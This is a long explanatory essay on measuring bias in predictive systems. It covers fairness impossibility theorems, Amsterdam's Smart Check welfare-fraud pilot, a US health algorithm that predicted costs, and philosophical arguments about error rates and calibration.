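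The first factor is the odds that a member of the group has an error. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, their false positive rates must be proportional to these odds. The odds are 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so group A's false positive rate must be four times group B's.

The table shows what happens when the office repairs its tool in different ways. Each cell gives group A's figure and then group B's.

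| Version | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 50% / 20% | 80% / 50% | 20% / 12.5% | 80% / 50% | 80% / 80% |
| Equal TPR and PPV | 50% / 20% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 92% |
| Equalized odds | 50% / 32% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 50% | 80% / 80% |
| Perfect predictor, 350 flags per group | 35% / 35% | 70% / 100% | 0% / 19% | 100% / 57% | 85% / 85% |

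The version with equal TPR and PPV is better than the original. It finds 60 more errors in group B, makes 60 fewer needless checks there and changes nothing for group A. Yet the gap in false positive rates doubles from 7.5 to 15 points, which makes the case of group A's lawyer look stronger. The equalized-odds version would close that gap by needlessly checking 160 people in group B rather than 40, without benefiting anyone in group A.

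The identity allows both groups to have the same PPV and error rates if a tool never flags anyone wrongly and misses the same share of errors in each group. PPV is then 1 and both false positive rates are zero, whatever the base rates. But if such a tool missed 20% of the errors in each group, about 17% of group A's unflagged applications would contain errors, compared with only 5% of group B's, so the negative predictive values would differ. When base rates differ, only a perfect predictor equalizes the error rates and both predictive values.

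### The theorem about risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in each group with a score of 70%, for example, the outcome occurs for 70%.
- Balance for the positive class: people for whom the outcome occurs have the same average score in both groups.
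- Balance for the negative class: people for whom it does not occur also have the same average score in both groups.

They show that a score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. A short proof starts from the fact that a calibrated score's average in any group equals the group's base rate. Let *x* be the average score of people for whom the outcome occurs and *y* the average of the others. Then

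*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same for both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

*p*_A − *p*_B = (*p*_A − *p*_B) × (*x* − *y*)

If the base rates differ, *x* − *y* must be 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, everyone for whom the outcome occurs must score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they don't guarantee balance. The hospital's infection scores were perfectly calibrated for two groups with the same base rate, but not balanced. Giving everyone a score of 50% would balance the scores, but they would be useless for distinguishing between patients.

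The theorem applies to any method of calculating the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this includes human decision-making, so an agency can't avoid the conflict by replacing its software with caseworkers.

Equal selection rates also conflict with equal predictive values when base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict under this condition, although some pairs are compatible if the scores are perfect or useless. Independence and sufficiency have no such exception, because if the same share of each group gets each score, and each score corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups, the outcome must be equally common in both.

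### What the theorems do not show

Each conception can be measured in several ways, and the theorems apply only to particular measures. The original benefits tool already satisfies one version of all three conceptions. Its spokesperson could point this out, but it would be a weak defense because both lawyers still had serious complaints.

The theorems rule out exact equality on several measures at once, but they allow improvement on all of them together. Suppose better records let the office find 450 of group A's 500 errors with 50 needless checks, and 180 of group B's 200 with 40. The gap between the groups would fall from 30 points to zero in true positive rates, from 30 to 8 in predictive values, from 7.5 to 5 in false positive rates and from 30 to 28 in selection rates. Accuracy would become unequal, at 90% for group A and 94% for group B, but both groups would be better off.

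How much inequality must remain depends on how far apart the base rates are. For yes-or-no decisions, Matsui Smola and Smola derive the bound

selection-rate gap + larger of the TPR and FPR gaps ≥ |*p*_A − *p*_B| × |TPR − FPR|

where TPR − FPR measures how well the tool tells the two kinds of application apart, in either group. With base rates 30 points apart and a TPR − FPR of 0.6, the gaps on the left must add up to at least 18 points. The equalized-odds version of the tool reaches this minimum exactly. If the base rates were only 2 points apart, the minimum would be 1.2 points, which few people would notice.

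Another way around the conflict is to treat scores and decisions separately. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), who worked out when calibrated scores can coexist with equal error rates in the decisions based on them. For example, an office could keep calibrated scores but use a different threshold for each group. The people it flagged could then fairly complain about unequal predictive values, as group B can in the equalized-odds version.

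Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models people as responding to the decision rule, and finds that a designer can then achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity. If a confusing form causes many of group A's errors, a benefits office could change the base rates more directly by making the form clearer. This would reduce both the errors and the conflict between fairness measures.

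Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, because two groups that differ in any way will differ on some further criterion. This is correct if fairness means that the groups' data are identical, which is a strange standard because the further criterion might concern a difference that harms nobody.

### Approximate equality on real data

Few people who complain about bias would object to a gap of half a percentage point. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, therefore asked how often a system could make false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values roughly equal across groups. Using whole percentages, they counted 3,640 possible combinations when each measure had to be exactly equal and 199,314 when each could differ by up to 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found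 many combinations even when the groups' base rates were almost 20 points apart.

This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also prove that approximate versions of their conditions require approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Their theorem leaves open how close "approximately" has to be.

Bell and colleagues then tested five real datasets: Ukrainian school examinations, Portuguese students' grades, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaires and US census records. They switched from differences to ratios, because false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% would count as equal under a 5-point tolerance. Each group's rate had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a reference group. They looked for lists of people that met this standard without reducing overall predictive value, with false positives making up 30% of each list. Only three of the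 32 combinations of an outcome and a group attribute had no suitable list of any length.

The size of the base-rate gap did not fully predict where they succeeded. They found no suitable list for the German examination, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils. The gap was slightly wider for long commutes in the census data, where base rates ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups, yet they found lists covering from 5% to 55% of people. Chouldechova's identity helps explain this because it depends on odds rather than percentages. The highest odds were about 3.9 times the lowest in the German case but only 2.4 times in the commuting case.

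These results are less encouraging than they sound because Bell and colleagues chose the lists knowing everyone's true outcome. They showed that suitable lists exist, but a developer who has to predict the outcomes may be unable to find one. They leave that problem to later work.

The tolerance can also hide large inequalities. The diabetes dataset has 520 patients, and the base rates are 90% for women and 45% for men. A list of 5% of the patients has 26 names, about 18 of them correct. If the list equalized the false positive rates and predictive values, it would include about 11% of the men who should be on it and 1% of the women. It would therefore miss 89% of these men and 99% of these women. These miss rates count as equal under the ratio test, partly because a short list misses nearly everyone in both groups.

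Something similar can happen with predictive values. Suppose the benefits office's tool found 80% of the errors in each group and needlessly flagged 35 people in group A and 48 in group B. It would pass all three ratio tests, with predictive values of 92% and 77%. But 23% of group B's flags would be wrong, nearly three times group A's 8%. An auditor who reports approximate fairness should state the tolerance and the actual rates.

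Matsui Smola and Smola calculated how much predictive power a system must lose to reach a given level of equality. They used COMPAS data and two census datasets on income, and split each dataset at random ten times. In all 30 trials, making error rates exactly equal levelled down again, because the system lost predictive power only for the group that was easier to predict.

### Equally accurate models with different disparities

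Developers can often build many models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about particular people, which is called model multiplicity. Training on a slightly different sample, or just changing the random numbers used in training, can produce a different model. One of these models may select people from two groups at much more similar rates than another.

In US disparate impact cases, a company can defend a disparity by showing that the practice causing it serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that meets the same need with a smaller disparity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines what this standard should mean for algorithms.

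They point out that good results on existing data are not enough. Anyone who knows the past outcomes can write a rule that picks exactly the right people in the old data and selects the same share of each group among recent applicants. The rule would look perfect but be worthless for new applicants. They propose requiring that an alternative be "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. A court would have to consider, for example, whether a plaintiff's complicated model had merely memorized the data.

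Laufer and colleagues show that reducing the disparity inevitably makes a model less accurate only if the model's accuracy is above a certain level, which depends on the groups' sizes and base rates. A company whose model is below that level cannot defend the disparity by claiming that a loss of accuracy is inevitable. In the benefits case, the level is 85%, because equalizing selection rates requires at least 300 mistakes in 2,000 applications. The office's tool is only 80% accurate, so it is mathematically possible to equalize the rates without losing accuracy. If the tool were 95% accurate, the gap could not fall below 20 points. Laufer and colleagues caution that even if a combination of accuracy and disparity is mathematically possible, there may be no reasonable model that achieves it.

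If a company misses a large improvement, the difficulty of the search is also a poor excuse. Determining whether any better alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But with full information about the population, an efficient algorithm can get as close to the least discriminatory model as one likes.

To see what a simple search achieves, the researchers trained 10,000 variants for each type of model and search method. They repeatedly drew up to 100 of these, picked the one with the smallest selection-rate gap on one set of data and tested it on another. On US census data about who earned more than $50,000, this reduced the gap by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points compared with the average candidate. Predictive performance also improved for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but got worse for logistic regression. On a much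 smaller German credit dataset, where the initial gap was tiny, the search made no significant difference.

Some improvements are therefore possible without a trade-off, but this kind of search found only modest ones. It often rejected the candidate that turned out to have the smallest gap on new data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should hesitate to punish a company merely for considering and rejecting a less discriminatory model, since this can happen in an honest search.

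A smaller gap in selection rates doesn't necessarily help the people who complained. The equalized-odds version of the benefits tool is as accurate as the original and reduces the gap from 30 points to 18, so it could count as a less discriminatory alternative. But it reduces the gap by flagging more of group B, which doesn't help group A.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an alternative must be at least as accurate for each group. This would stop a company from reducing a disparity by making its model less accurate for one group. The paper also develops a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that no such alternative exists. A plaintiff with little data may be unable to reject that hypothesis even if it is false, so failing to reject it is weak evidence in the company's favor.

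### Does fairness reduce accuracy?

People often say that a fairer system must be less accurate. The draft paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) collects examples of this claim from industry, government and academia. A Google policy paper says only that fairness methods "may require tradeoffs", while an industry consortium on model risk states flatly that enforcing a fairness criterion reduces accuracy.

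The claim is partly true, because adding a requirement can't improve the best achievable result on the original measure and may make it worse. The lender in Hardt, Price and Srebro's study started from the most profitable thresholds, so every fairness rule cost it money.

But few systems are as good as they could be. Developers stop when a model is good enough, and the random-forest search shows that some of them can then reduce a disparity and improve performance at the same time. Bell and colleagues also cite a study by Rodolfa and colleagues of four public policy problems, which found models with fair false negative rates and no loss of predictive value.

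Cofone goes further and denies that any general trade-off exists. One of his arguments is that some definitions of fairness, such as equalized odds, already include accuracy and so can't conflict with it. This is a mistake, because equalized odds requires equal error rates but not low ones. The lender had to make some decisions by lottery to satisfy equalized odds.

His main argument is better. Accuracy is always measured against a chosen outcome, which may be a poor substitute for what the decision-maker cares about. For example, if an employer trains a model to find applicants who resemble its current staff, a fairer model may be less accurate by that measure but better at finding good employees. This argument applies only where there is evidence that the recorded outcome is misleading.

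Whether making a system fairer reduces its accuracy therefore depends on the fairness measure, the outcome and how good the existing system is. A company that cites a trade-off should be able to say which alternatives it tried and how much less accurate each one was.

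## What happened when Amsterdam chose one conception?

Amsterdam spent several years building an AI tool to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and tried to make the tool's mistakes fall evenly across groups. The city had reason to be careful, because the Dutch national government had earlier used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts.

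### The tool and its training data

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and may send it to the investigations department. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced. According to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

Amsterdam began designing its tool, Smart Check, in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first decision about whom to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

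Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each feature raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The tool flagged applications that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.

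The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that deciding which were "investigation worthy" was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

### The first model's results

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reviewed the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model:

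| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. The size of the bias also depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants had 1.3 times the false positive share of Dutch applicants, but 1.7 times the false positive rate.

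These figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. They also imply that the model judged 60% of Dutch applicants and 58% of non-Dutch applicants correctly. The city could truthfully have called the model almost equally accurate for both groups, but flagging every non-Dutch applicant would have been slightly more accurate for that group than using the model.

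Base rates of 47% and 60% are surprisingly high, given that caseworkers flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. Either the tested applications were unusual or the reviewers had a broader idea of what deserved investigation, so the rates may not hold for ordinary applicants.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city chose to equalize the false positive share across groups because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread this burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that metric too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

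*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's general guide for developers, supports the focus on false positives when a system's interventions hurt the people it picks out, as in fraud detection. It also notes that developers can calculate the false positive share without counting the problems the system missed.

People who share the city's concern could still choose a different measure. Data scientists at the City of Amsterdam chose the false positive rate for another model, used to help decide which homes to inspect for illegal holiday rentals. They also reasoned that inspections are a burden, but concluded that all innocent people on the list should be equally likely to face one.

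The two measures give different results when base rates differ. Suppose Smart Check had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, which would have met the city's standard perfectly. With the base rates above, the false positive rate would have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants.

### Reweighting the training data

The first model's false positive share was almost twice as high for people with non-Western nationalities as for people with Western ones. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tried to correct only the nationality bias, by reweighting the training data. Among cases labeled as worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

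For example, suppose 400 of the 1,000 Western applicants in the training data have the label, as do 600 of the 1,000 non-Western applicants. The developers could count each labeled Western case and each unlabeled non-Western case as 1.25 cases, and every other case as 0.83. Half of each group's weighted cases would then have the label, so the model would be less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

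The reweighting achieved its main aim, as Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. This was to be expected, because the first model's flags were already less reliable for Dutch applicants. To even out the false positive shares, a model has to flag more Dutch applicants or fewer non-Dutch ones. Flagging more Dutch applicants tends to add doubtful cases, while flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants tends to leave the clearer ones.

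Results for full-time parents also got worse. The first model had already wrongly flagged them more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. The city later said that it had not considered whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

### Does reducing one disparity always increase another?

Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. It says that when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" widen the gap in false discovery rates, selection rates or both. The impossibility theorems don't prove this, because they allow the gaps to shrink together.

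Suppose a better model rightly flagged 300 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 400 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and wrongly flagged 100 and 110. With the same base rates as before, all four gaps would be smaller:

| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.4 |
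| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 3.4 |

A tool could exactly equalize the selection rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive share across groups, because the third is the product of the first two. For example, it could flag 300 of every 1,000 people in each group, 100 of them wrongly. The false positive rates would still differ, at 19% and 25%, because the groups have different base rates.

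Lighthouse Reports makes a stronger case about the model Amsterdam had. Without better information, the city could do little except change which applicants the model flagged, and reducing one gap did widen another. But no theorem explains the harm to parents. The city had not checked for that harm, so the result doesn't show that correcting for nationality must hurt some other group.

### The pilot

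In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on new applicants, this time with real consequences. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but began in April according to the City of Amsterdam's project overview. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%), according to Çapkurt (2025), *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, an article on legal protection against risk profiling. Employees then used a checklist to decide which of the 408 to pass on for investigation.

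The bias had now reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had shown the same two biases when the city tested them for comparison.

Accounts of the tool's effectiveness conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and barely changed the chance of finding a problem. The city's overview says the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports and the city may have counted at different stages, since employees could dismiss a flag before any investigation began. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had also fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

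In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out bias with certainty. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Çapkurt, vice-chair of a city commission on personal data that had approved the project, objects that nobody can ever be certain there is no bias. She thinks the question is how much bias is acceptable.

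She is right, and the city already had a way to answer that question. Under its handbook, developers should agree on limits with stakeholders before they analyze bias. The holiday-rental team accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 for false positive rates. If the city had applied the same limits to Smart Check's false positive shares, the first model's ratio of 1.29 for non-Dutch applicants would have failed, but the pilot's ratio of 1.22 for women would have passed.

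The difference between women and men could also have been due to chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, the ratio of 1.22 would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. The ratio's 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.94 to 1.58, which includes 1, or no difference.

### Possible causes of the failure

The choice of measure helps explain why the city accepted a wider gap in false discovery rates, but not why the bias reversed. By the same measure, the same reweighted model treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally in the first test but favored immigrants in the pilot.

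The threshold probably explains much of the excess flagging. Lighthouse Reports concludes that it was too low, because problem cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. Suppose half of the training cases and 7% of real applicants deserved investigation, and the two populations were otherwise alike. A real applicant who scored 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. To flag only people whose chance was above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. But raising the threshold would not necessarily have given each group an equal share of the needless checks.

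A change in the applicants could have caused the reversal. Reweighting corrects an imbalance in old cases, so it may be too strong or too weak for new applicants who differ from the old ones. When Lighthouse Reports says the bias reversed, it is comparing the original model on the earlier applications with the reweighted model on the later ones. Comparing both models on the pilot's applications would show how much of the reversal came from the reweighting.

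The labels may also have changed. In the first test, experts judged the flagged applications and nothing was at stake for the applicants, whereas in the pilot, employees judged them with a checklist and their decisions had consequences. If the employees were more lenient toward one group, more of that group's flags would count as mistakes, even if the model behaved as before. Missed problems are even harder to count. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official entry on the tool, unflagged applications went to ordinary staff, who could refer them for investigation but did not have to.

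The data the city shared are not enough to tell these causes apart. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, European privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so journalists sent code to officials, who ran it and returned the totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its totals for the reweighted model also differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding errors, although the overall findings were the same.

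Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model reweighted by nationality could still discriminate against women with a migration background. Nobody can check this from the totals, because they cover only one characteristic at a time, with women and migrants counted separately.

### Objections to building the tool at all

Long before the pilot, the Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and their representatives, wanted the city to stop the project. In March 2022 it objected to the use of age as a sign of risk, the amount of personal data involved and the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other features but continued. It told the elected city council about the project only in March 2023, the month it planned to start the pilot.

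The Participation Council called the tool "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the pilot's 1,582 applications would have included about 47 fraudulent ones, so at least 360 of the 408 people flagged would not have committed fraud. By Lighthouse Reports' account, the tool also increased the number of investigations. It would have had to reduce them for the city to defend it by replying that it was also looking for honest mistakes and that caseworkers were already investigating many people for no reason.

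The Participation Council thought the city should not score any applicants in this way, so equalizing the false positive share could not have satisfied it. Ending the project did not remove bias, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters that going back was itself a decision in favor of a biased process. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so.

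De Zwart asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. That tool would make mistakes too, but a needless letter about unclaimed benefits does much less harm than a needless investigation.

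## Which conception should govern a given decision?

The right conception of bias depends on the decision. Amsterdam counted needless investigations because an investigation hurts the person investigated, but the same count would matter much less for a tool that looks for people with unclaimed benefits. The choice also depends on the available records, because equal performance and well-distributed error both need records trustworthy enough to serve as a ground truth.

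### A health algorithm that predicted costs

US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The study used the product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and their insurance claims, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

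The software did not use race, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

This happened because the developer had trained the software to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sick people need expensive care. Its scores were well calibrated for costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible barriers to care, including transport, work, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices. Software that forecasts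 spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

An auditor could easily have missed this problem, because calibration for costs looked good and selection rates would not have revealed it. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those the hospital automatically put forward, so the software selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. An auditor enforcing demographic parity would have asked for fewer Black patients to be selected. Comparing selection rates is therefore not a safe fallback when the labels are suspect.

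To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without using race.

| Target | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
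| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled Black patients' share of those it flagged for the program. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the program's purpose.

The study's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise in Black patients' share from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only predict, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what changing the model's target can achieve.

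The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Switching to a target that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Human review had corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

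Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, call this problem label choice bias, a mismatch between the ideal target and the one the system predicts. In their experience it is far more common than software that predicts the right target but does so poorly for some groups. No automated check can find it, because a person has to say what the system ought to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues expect it in finance too, where datasets record income but not creditworthiness, and in criminal justice, where datasets record arrests but not crimes.

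### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes, and this can mislead an auditor. Suppose that in each of two groups, 400 of every 1,000 people reoffend. A tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't, so it treats the groups identically. The police arrest a random 75% of the reoffenders in group A, but only 50% in group B.

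| Measure | Truth, both groups | Arrest records, group A | Arrest records, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 29% | 35% |
| Positive predictive value | 73% | 55% | 36% |

The tool looks biased against group B when judged by arrests, because the police catch group B's reoffenders less often. To equalize the recorded false positive rates, a developer would have to flag more of group A or fewer of group B. Either change would make a fair tool harsher on group A relative to group B, although the police already arrest more of group A.

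Two of the measures remain valid. The selection rate doesn't use the arrest records, and the false negative rate is still correct because the people arrested are a random sample of those who reoffended.

In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) prove similar results for a firm that accepts or rejects people. The firm uses faulty data to choose thresholds that satisfy a fairness criterion, and Liao and Naghizadeh examine whether the thresholds still satisfy it on accurate data.

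| Fault in the data | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records list some qualified people in the disadvantaged group as unqualified | Still hold | Still hold | Fail |
| Records list some unqualified people in the advantaged group as qualified | Still hold | Generally fail | Still hold |
| Records understate the scores of the disadvantaged group | Generally fail | Generally fail | Generally fail |

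Experiments on two credit datasets and one census dataset mostly agreed with the proofs. On one credit dataset, for example, a rule meant to equalize false positive rates left a gap of about 4 percentage points when the labels were badly wrong, compared with less than 1 point when they were right.

Decisions can satisfy a fairness criterion and still be bad. When records wrongly listed qualified Black borrowers as unqualified, a lender following such a criterion raised its thresholds for both races. It then turned away reliable borrowers of both races more often, though at equal rates. Having no fairness criterion was worse, because the lender would then have shut out Black borrowers completely, even at fairly low rates of mislabeling.

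The proofs about labels also assume that the errors are random, so that every qualified person in the group is equally likely to be mislabeled. Real records may not fit this assumption. If the police mostly catch reoffenders who live near a busy station, and the tool's scores reflect where people live, the false negative rate will be wrong too.

### Hellman and Long on error rates

Even with perfect labels, people disagree about which measure matters morally. Loi and Heitz (2022) observe in *Is calibration a fairness requirement* that ProPublica's article on COMPAS contained no clear argument for treating unequal error rates as discrimination. Philosophers have since tried to supply such an argument or to show that none exists.

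The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that the ratio of false positives to false negatives is relevant to fairness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, setting the balance between the two errors means deciding how bad each one is. A court that would rather jail a harmless person than release a dangerous one should have the same preference whether the defendant is Black or white. If the ratio differs between groups, the court may be weighing the errors differently for each group. Hellman considers a difference in the ratio a sign of unfairness rather than proof, because the ratio also depends on the base rates.

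Hellman's ratio, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate, is weak evidence of a double standard by itself. In ProPublica's data, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The invented court that detained everyone with a 60% risk had a wider gap, with 2.2 for group A and 0.25 for group B, even though it used one threshold for everybody. The ratio still gives critics good reason to ask an agency how it set its threshold and what harms it considered.

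Robert Long argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He focuses on what the person using a score can learn from it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, quotes his argument that using miscalibrated scores is equivalent to applying "inappropriate decision thresholds". For example, if a tool overstates the risk of everyone in group A by 10 percentage points, an official threshold of 75% amounts to 65% for that group.

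According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long thinks fairness requires valuing the risk and harm of error equally for each group, so thresholds should differ where mistakes harm one group more. In the benefits case, the threshold was 75% because a needless check was three times as bad as a missed error. If group A's applicants had no savings, so that the delay from a needless check was four times as bad as a missed error, their threshold should be 80%.

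This seems a better account of fairness than equal false positive rates, because it is based directly on harm, which the rates indicate only indirectly. But someone has to estimate the harms, and an agency that wants to keep its threshold has an incentive to produce estimates that support it. Published error rates at least let outsiders see who bears the mistakes.

### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) goes further than Long. He lists eleven proposed statistical criteria and argues that at most one of them, calibration within groups, is necessary for a fair prediction.

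Hedden's argument rests on a thought experiment. Each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor uses the labeled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The predictor does not use the room, and no other method could be expected to do as well. He supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

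| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labeled 0.75, 8 labeled 0.125 | 10 labeled 0.6, 10 labeled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |

The predictor is calibrated but fails the other ten criteria. Since it is obviously fair to the people in both rooms, Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness. The two rooms have the same base rate, so unequal base rates can't explain the failures. The example is also a problem for Hellman's ratio, which is 3 in room A and 1 in room B even though nobody weighed the errors differently between the rooms.

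Hedden's conclusion concerns only whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group. He accepts that failing one of the ten criteria may be evidence of unfairness, and that even a calibrated predictor may be unfair for other reasons. He also accepts that people can use a fair prediction to make an unfair decision.

The case works as a counterexample, because one possible exception is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary. But this exception is extremely unlikely. If 40 people with these coins split at random into two rooms of 20, the chance that exactly these 20 end up in room A is about 1 in 138 billion. Luck of this kind can't explain a large gap between thousands of Black and white defendants, so the gap must have another cause, which may be unfair.

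### Replies to Hedden

One reply is that predictions about people differ in kind from predictions about coins. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a paper in which she and three colleagues argue that morally distinct types of predictions need different fairness constraints. One clear difference is that the label on a coin gives that coin's own chances, while a reoffending score depends on the records of other people who resembled the defendant, and on how the police treated them.

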